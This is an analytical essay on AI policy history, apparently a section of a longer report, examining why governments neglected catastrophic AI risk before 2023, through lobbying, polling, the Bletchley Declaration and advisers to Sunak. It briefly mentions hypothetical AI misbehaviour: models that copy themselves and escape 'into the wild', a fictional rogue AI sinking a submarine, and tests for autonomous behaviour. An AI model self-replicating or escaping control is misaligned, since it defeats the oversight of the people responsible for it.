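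The negotiators removed every use of "dangerous" that Bloomberg had quoted, along with the image of a machine seeking power. That left "alignment", the technical term for making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. Readers who know the field will recognise that the term implies a risk of losing control, but newspaper readers probably won't.

Embarrassment is one possible reason for the change. Some scientists would also object to the word "seek" because it implies that a program has motives, and some governments may not have believed in the danger. The edits are about equally likely under all three explanations, so they give little reason to favor one over the others.

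The passages Bloomberg quoted from the draft did not mention extinction either, so Britain had probably never asked other governments to accept the word. Officials had hoped to agree on the text by 25 October, so Sunak's own negotiators had probably settled for something milder by the time he quoted the extinction statement the next day. A speaker can attribute a claim to experts, but a government that signs a declaration adopts the claim as its own. The drafters could still have noted that experts had warned of extinction, a common diplomatic formula, but they did not.

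People who worried about extinction were mostly content with the Bletchley Declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, welcomed an international consensus that future systems could cause catastrophic harm. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the declaration did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone, but still graded its wording "maybe B+" and thought the number and importance of the signatory countries very good.

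### Private worry and a Tom Cruise film

The evidence that officials had long hidden their concern is much weaker. Biden saw demonstrations of ChatGPT in April and met the eight scientists before he spoke at the Air Force Academy. His private concern therefore preceded the speech by only weeks, which is normal because any politician hears about a subject before making a speech on it.

Before 2023, the officials who took the danger seriously enough to describe it, such as the 2016 White House staff and Mady Delvaux, mostly did so in public. The designers of the chip controls said little publicly about some of their expectations, but Ben Buchanan recalled that the obstacle was a lack of proof.

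An official who feared ridicule would probably not have written that down, so the lack of archival records is weak evidence against the ridicule explanation. Later recollections are more informative, because after 2023 an early worry about AI made a person look far-sighted, and anyone who had kept quiet about one had a reason to mention it. A few such accounts, supported by notes or witnesses from the time, would greatly strengthen the ridicule explanation.

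A film seems to have reinforced President Biden's concern about AI in 2023, whereas Boris Johnson's reference to the Terminator at the United Nations in 2019 had no visible effect on policy. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said in the interview reported by Fortune that the two had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed remarked that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, it would have given him plenty to worry about. The film opened in July, after Biden's Air Force Academy speech, so it cannot have started his concern.

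Reed's willingness to tell the story is more revealing. He was explaining a new presidential order to reporters, and he connected it with a Tom Cruise thriller. Seven months earlier, the White House press secretary had treated a question about AI killing everyone as theatrics. People had evidently become less afraid of sounding foolish, at least if they could also point to scientists.

### Whether the words cost anything

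Quoting a warning about extinction does not commit a leader to anything, so the new language may prove little. The measures that went with it varied widely. After quoting the warning, von der Leyen pointed to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, called for a global scientific panel on AI, and offered to let start-ups train their models on Europe's supercomputers. The supercomputer offer would increase the supply of advanced AI. She could have backed all three measures without having changed her mind about extinction.

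Guterres later created the advisory body he had promised. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, his first example of AI's progress was far less grave than nuclear war. It was a video of himself giving a speech in fluent Chinese, a language he does not speak.

In his speech, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute and repeated that Britain had invested £100 million in its taskforce, which he called more than any other country was spending on AI safety. He also promised another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in medicine and described an investment of almost £1 billion in a supercomputer. These sums suggest that the government had not reorganised its priorities around extinction. The uncertainty that made extinction safe to mention also gave Sunak a reason not to legislate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something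 they did not yet fully understand.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) distinguished the declaration's "warm words" from the summit's concrete results, such as the testing agreement and the scientific report. He thought those results were near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. He also thought Sunak would have been pleased that the television news focused on driverless cars and cancer cures rather than on machines making people obsolete.

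Strong language and strong action did not go together in 2023. Biden, who had said only that some scientists were "very worried", signed the order that imposed legal duties on developers. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full, but the measures she offered were mostly already under way or had other purposes. How often leaders mentioned extinction is therefore a poor measure of how seriously their governments took it.

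Fear of ridicule explains reasonably well why officials avoided talking about extinction, but it explains less well why governments had committed so little money and staff. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, officials would have had plans ready for when they could speak openly, and the British government would not have needed to convert a taskforce founded for another purpose. But the new language did make a practical difference to some civil servants. Sunak told the AI Safety Institute to examine everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", so its staff could work on a loss of human control as part of their ordinary duties.

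## What the AI companies' calls for regulation say about lobbying

AI companies had an obvious motive to keep catastrophic risk off the official agenda, because a government that took the risk seriously might restrict their products. The lobbying explanation for governments' neglect holds that companies therefore opposed official attention to the risk, that governments complied, and that governments would otherwise have acted.

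In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate his own industry. There are three ways to read this:

- The explanation was wrong, because companies had never kept governments away from the subject.
- The explanation was right until 2023, when the companies' interests changed and they stopped resisting.
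- The calls were themselves lobbying, meant to shape future rules or to distract politicians from the harm that AI products were already doing.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records most of what Altman told the Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". He named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules, and thought American power over the chip supply could help make such rules work. According to SecurityWeek, he also wanted a new agency to block models that could copy themselves and escape "into the wild".

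Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated. He was one of at least four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". His account of the timing fits the evidence explanation better than the lobbying one, although politicians seldom credit lobbyists with setting their agenda.

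The companies disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She said IBM had held this position for years. Under that approach, a developer of a powerful general-purpose model would have had few duties until somebody used the model for something risky.

### OpenAI in Brussels

OpenAI had been making a similar case in private. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used European Commission documents to reconstruct the company's lobbying on the AI Act. Three OpenAI staff met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper in which it argued that by itself "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". High-risk systems would have been legally required to meet standards for transparency, traceability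 and human oversight.

OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if their output could pass for a person's work. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the amendment and created a separate category for foundation models with fewer duties, though these included risk assessments. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the burden on large AI providers, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

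A company can consistently argue that GPT-3 needs no special rules and that a much more capable successor needs a licence, so Altman's testimony was not necessarily insincere. Someone might take that position out of sincere fear of future models or to protect products already on sale. The threshold for requiring a licence would have determined whether OpenAI's existing business needed one, but Altman did not specify it in his opening statement.

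The Brussels documents are a better test of whether the companies' interests changed in 2023. OpenAI resisted binding duties before it released ChatGPT, and in May 2023 Altman told reporters that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. So OpenAI was still resisting costly rules while its chief executive was warning about the most powerful systems. Its position changed more clearly two years later, when Altman told the Senate that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). That was a move away from regulation, the opposite of the change that would have ended the neglect.

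### Whether the companies had anything to defeat

Lobbyists normally need a proposal to oppose, and governments had made few about catastrophic risk. In 2016 the White House only asked companies to report their progress voluntarily. Mady Delvaux's draft on robots in the European Parliament came closer to such a proposal, but Kaja Kallas's amendments to it don't mention any company that wanted it weakened. The high-risk provisions that OpenAI opposed in 2022 would have bound AI developers, but they dealt with transparency and oversight rather than mass death or loss of control.

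Companies can also exert influence without leaving a trace, because officials may not bother to propose what they expect industry to defeat. This is hard to rule out, but governments took other steps that technology companies disliked, such as proposing the AI Act and restricting chip sales to China. It is unclear why officials willing to do this would have been too intimidated to pay a few specialists to study catastrophic risk, which would have cost the companies nothing.

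The explanation also groups together very different companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were established platforms in advertising, online shopping or cloud computing. They had reason to worry about rules on data, bias and transparency, and the experience and money to lobby on them. Newer laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were more concerned about catastrophe. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's founders had believed from the start that AI "creates serious risks", but OpenAI didn't meet the Commission until 2022. So before 2023 the laboratories that talked about extinction had little influence, and the most influential companies had little reason to lobby on it because no legislature was close to regulating it.

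The division between the platforms and the AI labs is blurred, because Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed the extinction statement after Google had lobbied to soften the AI Act. Still, the platforms' record on ethics rules is not evidence that the industry was suppressing discussion of catastrophe.

### When the lobbyists arrived

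OpenSecrets, an American group that tracks money in politics, counts the organisations whose lobbying disclosures mention AI. Its analysis, republished in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found hardly any in the 2000s and early 2010s. The number passed 100 in the late 2010s, partly because companies had begun to describe their existing software as AI. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, gives 158 organisations for 2022 and 451 for 2023. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives a slightly later count of 460 for 2023.

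By 2025, 774 organisations were lobbying on AI, which OpenSecrets reports as a 423% increase from 2020. That implies about 148 organisations in 2020, so if the counts are comparable, the number hardly grew in the two years before ChatGPT's release. It then nearly tripled in 2023, when governments began to talk about catastrophe. If lobbying had kept governments ignoring catastrophic risk, one might expect it to have been heavy before 2023.

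The counts are a crude measure of influence because they include any client whose lobbying mentioned AI, whether it wanted to prevent safety tests or sell software to the navy. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* lists the US Chamber of Commerce as the client with the most AI lobbyists in 2023, with 81, followed by the tax-software company Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. Nobody knows how much these organisations spent on AI lobbying. A hundred and fifty organisations could also have been enough to have influence when hardly anyone was opposing them. But their number matters little if they rarely lobbied on catastrophic risk.

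The lobbying may have had more effect after the turn. ABC News reports that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because Congress had not moved on any bill to regulate AI. But lobbyists benefit from taking credit, and Congress is slow even when the harm is plain. Durbin told the May hearing that his committee had only just approved bills on the abuse of children through social media, an issue that had gone without attention for almost two decades. Congress might well have passed no AI law even if nobody had lobbied against one.

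### The commitments of July 2023

The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House on 21 July show what kind of oversight they would accept without a legal duty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises. They would:

- test models for dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and let outsiders test them too;
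- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. Nobody was assigned to check on the companies. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did the kind of testing they were promising.

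In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. They scored 16 companies, including eight that had joined in September 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic got 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

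A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company broke its word. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail may weaken them. In other respects the scoring was generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks on the promise to label them, and a company earned credit for a constructive step even if it also did something that undermined that step. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, mostly because the promises were vague.

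All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of danger on the list, and only they had an agreement giving the American safety institute access to their models. The laboratories that had talked most about catastrophe therefore did more than the rest about extreme risks, which counts against the idea that their warnings were only for show. But Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behaviour.

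Later promises had similar weaknesses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published plans against 65 criteria and found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

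### Capture and distraction

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, and it doesn't require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard argument that an industry has more money than the general public and cares more about each rule, so over time the rules drift towards its preferences. The drift is stronger where technology changes fast and the companies know much more about it than the regulator does.

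The British safety institute shows how this can happen without a lobbying campaign. After the companies refused to hand over model weights in 2023, officials concluded, according to TIME, that staying on good terms with them mattered far more than pressing them, because the institute's tests depended on their cooperation. The institute often does not publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

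Some critics suspected that Altman wanted licences to keep competitors out. GeekWire reported that he told senators oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, and OpenAI would have been one of the first to need a licence. A rich company can afford the paperwork more easily than a challenger can, but a challenger below the licensing threshold would not have needed a licence. The effect on competition would have depended on the threshold and the cost of a licence, neither of which Congress settled. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes centralised regulation of AI, notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new barriers against competitors.

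The laboratories had also begun to develop ideas for regulation before Altman testified. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), an April paper co-written by Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the goals of AI regulation and rely on markets and industry research for the technical methods. This would give companies a large role, but it is a substantive proposal.

Other critics think the warnings were a diversion. Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI executives with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was incomplete. In his view, AI executives drew attention to imaginary future disasters so that documented problems such as discrimination and fake videos would seem small. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen praised the American voluntary commitments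 seconds after quoting the extinction statement.

His historical claims are weaker. He writes that American government documents from 2016 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but the White House report of October 2016 did discuss human extinction. He also cites the pause letter as an example of executives' duplicity, because Elon Musk and others signed it and then did not pause, but the heads of the three laboratories did not sign it.

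Altman's Senate testimony does not fit well with the idea that AI companies talked about extinction to distract politicians. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by discussing jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction. Senators spent much of the session on elections, songwriters' royalties and local newspapers.

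Talk of extinction did not push present harms off the agenda in 2023. The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act two weeks after the extinction statement, and the July commitments covered bias and privacy. Present harms may still lose attention more slowly. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, and links current priorities in AI safety partly to company-led initiatives. GZERO Media concluded that self-interest and sincere alarm can coexist in the executives' renewed warnings in 2026.

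### Weak measures rather than missing concern

Lobbying explains the weakness of the measures better than it explains governments' earlier lack of concern. In Europe, OpenAI argued against specific duties, and the Parliament's text dropped them. In the United States, companies agreed to commitments too vague to enforce. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several ways of governing AI, rates voluntary commitments as the weakest design it examined, because the laboratories define the risks, choose the tests and can revise their commitments on their own.

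Even here, lobbying is only part of the explanation. British ministers had their own reasons for avoiding legislation in 2023, including that they wanted economic growth and were unsure about the technology. The French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for foundation models that autumn because they wanted strong AI companies of their own. President Biden imposed reporting duties on the same companies that had just made voluntary commitments.

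Neither Washington nor London created the licensing system Altman had publicly requested. If company pressure prevented it, the pressure must have come from other firms, such as those that shared IBM's preference for regulating uses of AI, or from OpenAI itself in private. The documents from Brussels make private opposition plausible, but they concern a different law and mostly predate his request.

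## Whether public opinion led or followed governments

Voter indifference, like lobbying, may have kept catastrophic risk off the agenda before 2023. On this account, politicians would have acted sooner if voters had cared.

Pollsters can ask people whether they fear that AI will end humanity, which measures opinion. They can also ask people to name the country's most important problem and count how many mention AI unprompted, which measures salience. Salience is the relevant measure, because politicians lose votes over the subjects that voters raise themselves. If public indifference explains why governments ignored the risk, salience should have been low before 2023 and should have risen shortly before governments moved.

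### What people had been answering since 2015

Many Americans had been worried about AI for years. In spring 2015, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that machines with AI could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent said they were very worried and 28% somewhat worried. Among people with no more than a high school education, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Politicians and senior officials are mostly graduates, so their colleagues' views would have been a poor guide to how many voters were worried.

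In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford University surveyed 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Its chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected them to be good. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

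The researchers combined the answers using the same method as an earlier survey of AI experts. The public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026 and the experts' in 2061, although the experts were asked about a machine that had to meet a higher standard. Voters would have given White House officials in 2016 a much earlier date than the experts did.

But the same respondents did not treat AI as urgent. In *General attitudes toward AI*, they rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years, though perhaps they expected the worst to come later. In one experiment, telling some respondents about AI's threat to humanity did not change their views on military AI or cooperation with China. If the fear didn't affect these views, it gave politicians little to respond to.

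Zhang and Dafoe wrote in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that public opinion "has not shaped much of these conversations" about AI, although it had shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. Governments were neglecting a danger that a large minority of Americans already feared when asked about it. If voters are to blame for the neglect, it must be because they seldom thought about AI, not because they were unworried by it.

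### Polls and official moves in 2023

In late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before governments had acted, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question it had asked in 2015. In April, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The news story *Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey from May.

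Other pollsters measured salience. Gallup (2023) asked Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Ipsos (2023) asked a similar question in Britain, and Ipsos (2024) reports the results for the month after the Bletchley summit. The Economist/YouGov (2023) gave Americans a fixed list of issues to rate. The table shows these polls alongside the main official actions.

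| Date in 2023 | Poll or official move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26–30 January | Monmouth University Poll, 805 Americans | 55% very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence |
| 29 March | British white paper | Existing regulators keep responsibility for AI |
| April | YouGov, 20,810 Americans | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 3–25 April | Gallup, 1,013 Americans | Under 0.5% name computers or technology as the top problem |
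| 9–15 May | Reuters/Ipsos poll, 4,415 Americans | 61% see AI as a potential threat to civilisation |
| 24 May–12 June | Sunak's statements and summit announcement | Britain takes up extreme risks |
| 8–11 July | The Economist/YouGov, 1,500 Americans | AI is not among the 15 issues offered |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments at the White House | Seven companies promise safety tests |
| 4–11 October | Ipsos, 1,017 people in Britain | No separate entry for AI or technology |
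| 30 October–2 November | Biden's order and the Bletchley summit | Reporting duties; joint declaration |
| 8–13 December | Ipsos, 1,005 people in Britain | AI is not among the top ten issues |

The three opinion figures (55%, 46% and 61%) do not form a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. Calling something a potential threat to civilisation is easier than fearing that it will kill everyone. Only Monmouth's two polls used the same wording, and its figure rose by 11 points in eight years, more than sampling error alone would probably produce. All three polls were American, whereas the government that changed course most abruptly that spring was British.

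The pause letter did not noticeably change what people called the country's main problem. Gallup began its April interviews twelve days after the letter appeared, and about two of 1,013 respondents, after weighting, named computers and technology. Answers to this question can change quickly after a shock. The share naming guns rose from 1% in March to 7% in April, after a gunman killed six people at a school in Nashville on 27 March, within a week of the letter.

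In Britain, the October list from Ipsos had no separate line for AI, although it had lines for the royal family and for Northern Ireland, which fewer than one person in 200 mentioned. Some people may have mentioned AI and been counted in the 11% under "Other". In December, after the summit, the tenth most common answer was crime, at 7%.

These questions measure concern about AI only roughly. Gallup has no category for AI alone, and a person who fears that AI will take their job may answer "jobs". People also seldom rank a slow or uncertain danger above the price of food.

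The Ipsos figures raise a more serious problem for the explanation. In October 2023 only 2% of people in Britain mentioned nuclear weapons and 2% mentioned pandemics, the two dangers that the extinction statement set beside AI. Evidently a government can keep working on a danger that few people mention once it has institutions for it, as most governments do for these two. But most of those institutions date from times of great public fear, so voters may still matter when a government decides whether to create one.

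### Polls that campaigners used

Some of the most striking poll figures from 2023 come from people who wanted governments to act. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper written for the Bletchley summit, cites polls credited to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, and Control AI, the campaign Miotti belongs to. In these polls, 83% of respondents believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 82% preferred to slow its development, and 78% supported a "global watchdog". YouGov did the fieldwork, so the samples were probably sound. But respondents only had to think a catastrophe was possible, and hardly anyone objects to a watchdog before learning its drawbacks.

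Support falls when a question becomes more specific. In a 2022 MITRE and Harris poll of 2,050 people, 82% said AI should be regulated, according to AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of American polls. A few months later Monmouth asked about a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves drugs, and 55% were in favour. Part of the gap may come from the method, since one poll was online and the other by telephone.

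Campaigners and sympathetic researchers were also quick to collect such figures. On 14 April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans on AI regulation, extinction risk and a pause in AI research, partly to check YouGov's results from the same month. From then on, anyone lobbying a minister could cite fresh evidence of public concern. Miotti, though, was trying to influence a summit that Sunak had already called. When Sunak and Biden explained their reasons in public, they cited scientists and company heads.

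### Who moved first

If the public moved first, its concern should have risen before May 2023. Monmouth's figures fit this, but the rise could have come at any time between 2015 and January 2023, and the issue's salience did not rise at all. American support for a regulator in January 2023 also had no visible effect on the British white paper in March.

If governments moved first, the public should have become more anxious after ministers began to talk about extinction. People sometimes take their views on technical subjects from politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that Swedish voters followed their parties' positions on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. But a prime minister's speeches, a summit and a declaration did not put AI among Britain's top ten issues, and Gallup (2024) still recorded technology at 1% or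 less in every reading it published up to June 2024.

The remaining possibility is that the public and governments were both reacting to ChatGPT and to the press. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and kept 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. The number of these articles grew markedly from January 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Eleven articles dealt mainly with long-term or existential risk. One mathematician wrote four of those, and none were by politicians or computer scientists.

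Politicians were clearly not leading that debate, but it was not mostly about catastrophe either. Of the 74 articles, 32 made no central argument about risk and 31 dealt with immediate risks, which writers emphasised more after ChatGPT's release. Newspaper editors also choose which opinion pieces to print, so the count reflects who had access to those pages more than what the public thought. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite research showing that English-language news covered generative AI in bursts around new products and policy debates. Journalists were therefore partly following governments, which makes it hard to treat the press as an independent cause.

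Press coverage also explains less of the fear of extinction than one might expect. In both 2015 and 2023, Monmouth found that people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. The share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 35% between the two polls. But if following the news doesn't make people more worried, a larger audience cannot by itself account for the 11-point rise in worry. Americans under 35 were the most likely to have heard a lot and the least likely to worry.

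Much of the fear probably predates the news. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a Sentience Institute analysis of American attitudes, lists science fiction alongside mass media among the sources of public concern. People who grew up with films about rebellious machines could have answered yes to Monmouth's question before chatbots appeared. The same films helped make the subject embarrassing for officials, so they may have spread the worry while making it harder for politicians to act on it.

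ChatGPT is still the most likely common cause of the wider interest in AI. By late January, 60% of Americans had heard of it or something like it. In June, 72% of adults in Britain told the Office for National Statistics that they could at least partly explain what AI is. On catastrophic risk, however, the polls suggest that voters' views hardly changed, while ministers' views did.

### Concern through the retreat

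If public opinion drove policy, governments would have retreated in 2024 and 2025 only if the public had become less worried. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, summarises a mid-2025 YouGov poll in which 43% of Americans were worried that AI could contribute to human extinction and 47% expected its overall effect on society to be negative. YouGov had put the extinction figure at 46% in April 2023, with somewhat different wording, so the wiki's view that the poll shows growing concern is doubtful on extinction. Worry about extinction stayed roughly level while governments lost interest.

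The issue also stayed low among the public's priorities. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of Americans named computers and technology in August and September 2026, and the share was no higher in any month from March on, even as officials again expressed alarm about AI. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living.

A government could therefore take up catastrophic risk in 2023 and drop it two years later without many voters noticing either decision. This weakens the claim that indifferent voters caused the neglect, because they were just as indifferent when it ended. But the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem never reached 2% in any month of the polls, so nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when many voters raise the subject themselves.

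Public indifference may have mattered more for legislation. A prime minister can host a summit on his own authority, but a law on frontier models takes up parliamentary time and makes enemies of rich companies, and politicians who take that on usually want voters to reward them for it. In a January 2023 Monmouth poll, a modest majority favoured a federal AI agency, including 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. A senator who knew those figures would have seen a partisan split and expected almost nobody to vote on the issue.

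## Whether the right advocates had been missing

Hardly any voters raised AI unprompted, so a politician who took an interest in catastrophic risk before 2023 had most likely heard about it from a specialist. Two explanations of why governments ignored the risk concern these specialists. The first is that people who feared a catastrophe seldom approached governments and had nobody working inside them. The second involves the researchers and campaigners worried about bias, privacy and unfair decisions, who are often called the AI ethics community. On this account, they had already set the agenda and left no room for anything else.

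If the first explanation is right, people worried about catastrophic AI risk should have gained access to governments shortly before those governments acted. If the second is right, official attention to one set of harms should fall when attention to the other rises.

### Advocates before the turn

People worried about superintelligence wrote to the White House in 2016, so it is not literally true that nobody had approached governments. But they had little money or organisation. That changed over the next few years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources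 and many of whose members consider AI one of the gravest dangers. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, went on to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. In Britain, former civil servants founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2020. A lack of advocates therefore explains why governments neglected the risk in 2016 better than it explains why they still did in 2022.

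Britain also had an insider in Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019 and 2020 and had written about AGI safety on his blog before he entered Downing Street. His advertisement for unconventional recruits opened with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Few advisers have had more influence over a prime minister, yet no programme on catastrophic AI risk followed. Brexit and the pandemic took up most of his time, so this is only moderate evidence that access was not enough.

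Some people worried about catastrophic AI risk chose to stay away from government. In an online discussion after ChatGPT's release, one participant argued that the most pessimistic people in the field had been far too pessimistic about governments. Another conceded that between about 2018 and 2021 he had expected little from policy, and that events had since alarmed more people than he had thought possible. His main reason had been that he knew of no policy that seemed likely to help, which partly explains why he did not advocate for one. His pessimism may also have been accurate at the time, because governments then showed little sign of being ready to listen.

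### The advisers around Sunak

On 14 September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. She reported that advisers sympathetic to effective altruism, along with Sunak's close contact with the AI companies, had helped push existential risk up the British agenda. Her evidence included posts, grants and friendships, and several of the posts can be dated.

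| Person | Role | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student | AI policy adviser in the technology department | April 2023 |
| Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Chair of the AI taskforce | 14 June 2023 |
| Matt Clifford, technology investor | The Prime Minister's representative for the summit | Late August 2023 |
| Jess Whittlestone, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Secondment to the technology department, one day a week | Being arranged in August 2023 |
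| Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger | Adviser and researcher at the taskforce | September 2023 |

Sunak's position changed between 24 May and 12 June. Only Rajkumar was in place by then, as one adviser in a large department. Hogarth was appointed on 14 June, according to the UK government's declaration of his interests. Sunak therefore mostly recruited these people because he had changed course.

Clifford said much the same at an effective altruism conference in London in June. He urged the audience to join the government or go on secondment to it, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides", and said that most people in policy did not know the standard arguments about AI risk. His account supports the idea that insiders had been scarce, and the recruitment came after the turn. By September the taskforce had hired researchers from organisations including the Center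 for AI Safety and Redwood Research, another American safety group. According to Computer Weekly, the taskforce claimed to have increased the state's expertise tenfold in 11 weeks.

Advocates outside government are a more plausible cause. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, and the Prime Minister quoted its statement. Advocates also helped shape how the government acted on its new interest. In July 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper on regulating "frontier" models with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to its own memo, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented the paper to Sunak's AI advisers, and by September the government had added "frontier" to the taskforce's name. Markus Anderljung, head of policy at the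 Centre for the Governance of AI, had earlier advised the Cabinet Office. He also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the history of British AI policy, so that history is well informed but hardly neutral on this question.

The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy, and a spokesperson said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that the movement served AI companies, arguing that people inspired by it had been warning about AI before the current laboratories existed. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies. Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee that she and Hogarth had reviewed his holdings in detail and were arranging safeguards for each one.

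Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with the movement, told Politico that think tanks concerned with existential risk had been petitioning the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it", he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." He had no obvious reason to play down his own side's skill. If he is right, the government became more receptive to advocates who had been there all along.

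### Fellows in Washington

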